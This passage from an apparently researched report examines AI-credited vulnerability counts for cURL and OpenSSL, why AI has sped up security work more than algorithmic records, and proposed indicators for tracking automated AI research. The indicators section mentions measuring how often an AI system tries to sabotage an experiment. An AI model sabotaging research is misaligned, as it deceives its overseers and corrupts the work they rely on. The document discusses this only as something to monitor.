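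The counts also depend on how hard people look and on what the maintainers accept. Stenberg (2026) explains in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that cURL's maintainers accepted no reports in July 2026 because they needed a rest. In June, a security engineer spent a week on cURL, probably using OpenAI's models, and found 22 issues. Only one was a confirmed vulnerability when Stenberg (2026) reported on the work in *Daniel's week*.

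In November, Anthropic's scanning service sent cURL 45 suspected vulnerabilities in a single email. The maintainers confirmed five, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and rejected the other four. They had recently tightened their criteria for low-severity vulnerabilities, so they would probably have confirmed more than five a year earlier.

None of this measures how important the discoveries were. The number of cURL flaws above low severity rose from 2 in 2025 to 14 by late June 2026, so the increase wasn't limited to minor flaws, though only 3 of the 14 had an AI credit. OpenSSL fixed one high-severity flaw in 2025 and had fixed two in 2026 when SecurityWeek (2026) reported on the second. OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.5* lists eight flaws for the first 17 days of November, all of low severity.

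Attackers have not found much more to exploit. Rapid7 (2026), a security company, counted twice as many new high-severity and critical flaws in the second quarter of 2026 as a year earlier, but the number of newly exploited ones stayed at about 40. Garrity (2026) found in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* that published flaws rose by 45% in the first half of 2026, compared with the previous six months, while known exploited flaws rose by 10%.

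Delay explains some of that gap, since attackers often start using a flaw months after its publication. Garrity also counted the flaws that attackers exploited within 31 days of publication and found about 200, close to the 196 in 2024 and 194 in 2025, so delay can't explain the whole gap. Attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 flaws credited to AI, or 1.3%, about the same share as for all flaws.

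Discoveries of flaws rose eightfold while the number exploited stayed steady, so the rise isn't an eightfold change in security. The new discoveries may still be useful, because finding a flaw first gives people a chance to fix it before anyone exploits it. Counts of algorithmic records have the same problem, since the autumn's theoretical results greatly increased the number of records without making programs faster.

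### Why fields differ

In August, METR was puzzled that progress in algorithms had not sped up as it had in security. It noted that in January Yuksekgonul and colleagues had used AI to beat the best known results on all five optimisation problems they tried, at trivial cost. METR suggested that the two fields might differ in how much people spend on AI, how hard the work is for AI, how much people disclose, or how good the data are. The results since August make some of these explanations more plausible than others.

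**Money** clearly matters, but it doesn't fully explain the results. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in model credits for finding and fixing security flaws, and OpenAI's October release followed attempts on thousands of problems. Yet OpenAI probably spent roughly $10,000 at most on each group of results. METR let each agent spend about as much on the NanoGPT program, and the best one gained only 1.5%. METR also quotes the AI researcher Jerry Tworek, who remarked on how little had come of all the tokens people had used on the NanoGPT contest.

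Similar spending evidently produced very different results, although the models were different and a theorem is hard to compare with a faster program. This points to a difference in how hard the problems were. Proofs are easier to check than small gains in training speed, but that can't fully explain the results. People could check proofs about the matrix exponent just as easily in 2025, when AI had contributed nothing to it. The models changed after that, so a field that looks too hard for AI can come within its reach in months. Epoch AI warns that the acceleration it found may not extend to tasks whose results are hard to verify, and the theoretical results don't test that.

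**Disclosure** is a good explanation for AI training methods, which companies have strong reasons to keep secret. Companies may also hold back the tools. Anthropic said it had limited how much its public model Fable 5 helps with developing frontier language models, so outsiders may have weaker assistance than the company's own staff. Secrecy can't explain the Stockfish case, because Stockfish's code is public.

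**Data quality** accounts for much of the uncertainty about Gurobi, CIFAR-10 and the Hutter Prize, where new figures are rare. With such poor data, we could easily miss a doubling in those series, but we could hardly miss a change like cURL's, so the difference between security and these series is partly real.

Another reason is how much is left to find. cURL's code has built up over thirty years, and Stenberg notes that AI tends to find problems that no user ever ran into. A new tool can find many of these old flaws quickly. Stockfish and Gurobi have long used paid staff or thousands of automated tests to find improvements, so they probably have fewer left to find. If that is right, the rise in security flaws found may be a long but one-time increase, and the number of new finds should fall once the old code is clean.

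### Indicators for tracking automated AI research

A series of records covers only the results of research, but several of these explanations concern what goes into it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 indicators that companies, governments and outside groups could collect. Six of them mainly concern human oversight and include measures of how often AI-written work contains errors or an AI system tries to sabotage an experiment. The other eight are more useful for telling whether AI is speeding up research.

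| Indicator | Possible sign of automation | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| AI's scores on research tasks | Scores rise | Tests leave out vague goals and long projects |
| People, AI and mixed teams on the same tasks | AI alone does best | Results depend on the people's skill |
| Computation needed for a fixed score | Falls faster each year | Doesn't show who found the savings |
| Gains that staff report | Reported gains rise | People misjudge their own productivity |
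| How researchers spend their time | More time directing and checking AI | Company priorities may have changed |
| Number of researchers | Falls | May rise while people remain the bottleneck |
| Share of computing used by AI inside the company | Rises | Demand from customers also affects it |
| Computing's share of research spending | Rises | Bigger training runs have the same effect |

The computation needed to reach a fixed score is the closest measure of algorithmic progress. Chan and colleagues think companies could calculate it from existing data or with some extra training runs, but linking a change to AI would still require a second indicator. If the computation needed began to fall faster while the number of researchers stayed flat and AI's share of the company's computing rose, hiring would be an unlikely cause.

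Most of the indicators measure automation that has already happened, and they may not change in proportion to the speed of progress. Suppose AI does 95% of the work instantly and people do the remaining 5% at their old speed. Research is then 20 times as fast as it was without AI. If AI then automates half of that 5%, the automated share rises by only 2.5 points, to 97.5%, but the speed of research doubles, to 40 times the original.

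Companies would also have to report on themselves, and might understate automation to avoid regulation. Chan and colleagues suggest that outside groups check the figures and that governments collect the most sensitive ones confidentially. METR's assessment of Anthropic was close to such a check, although redactions kept most of its best evidence from the public.
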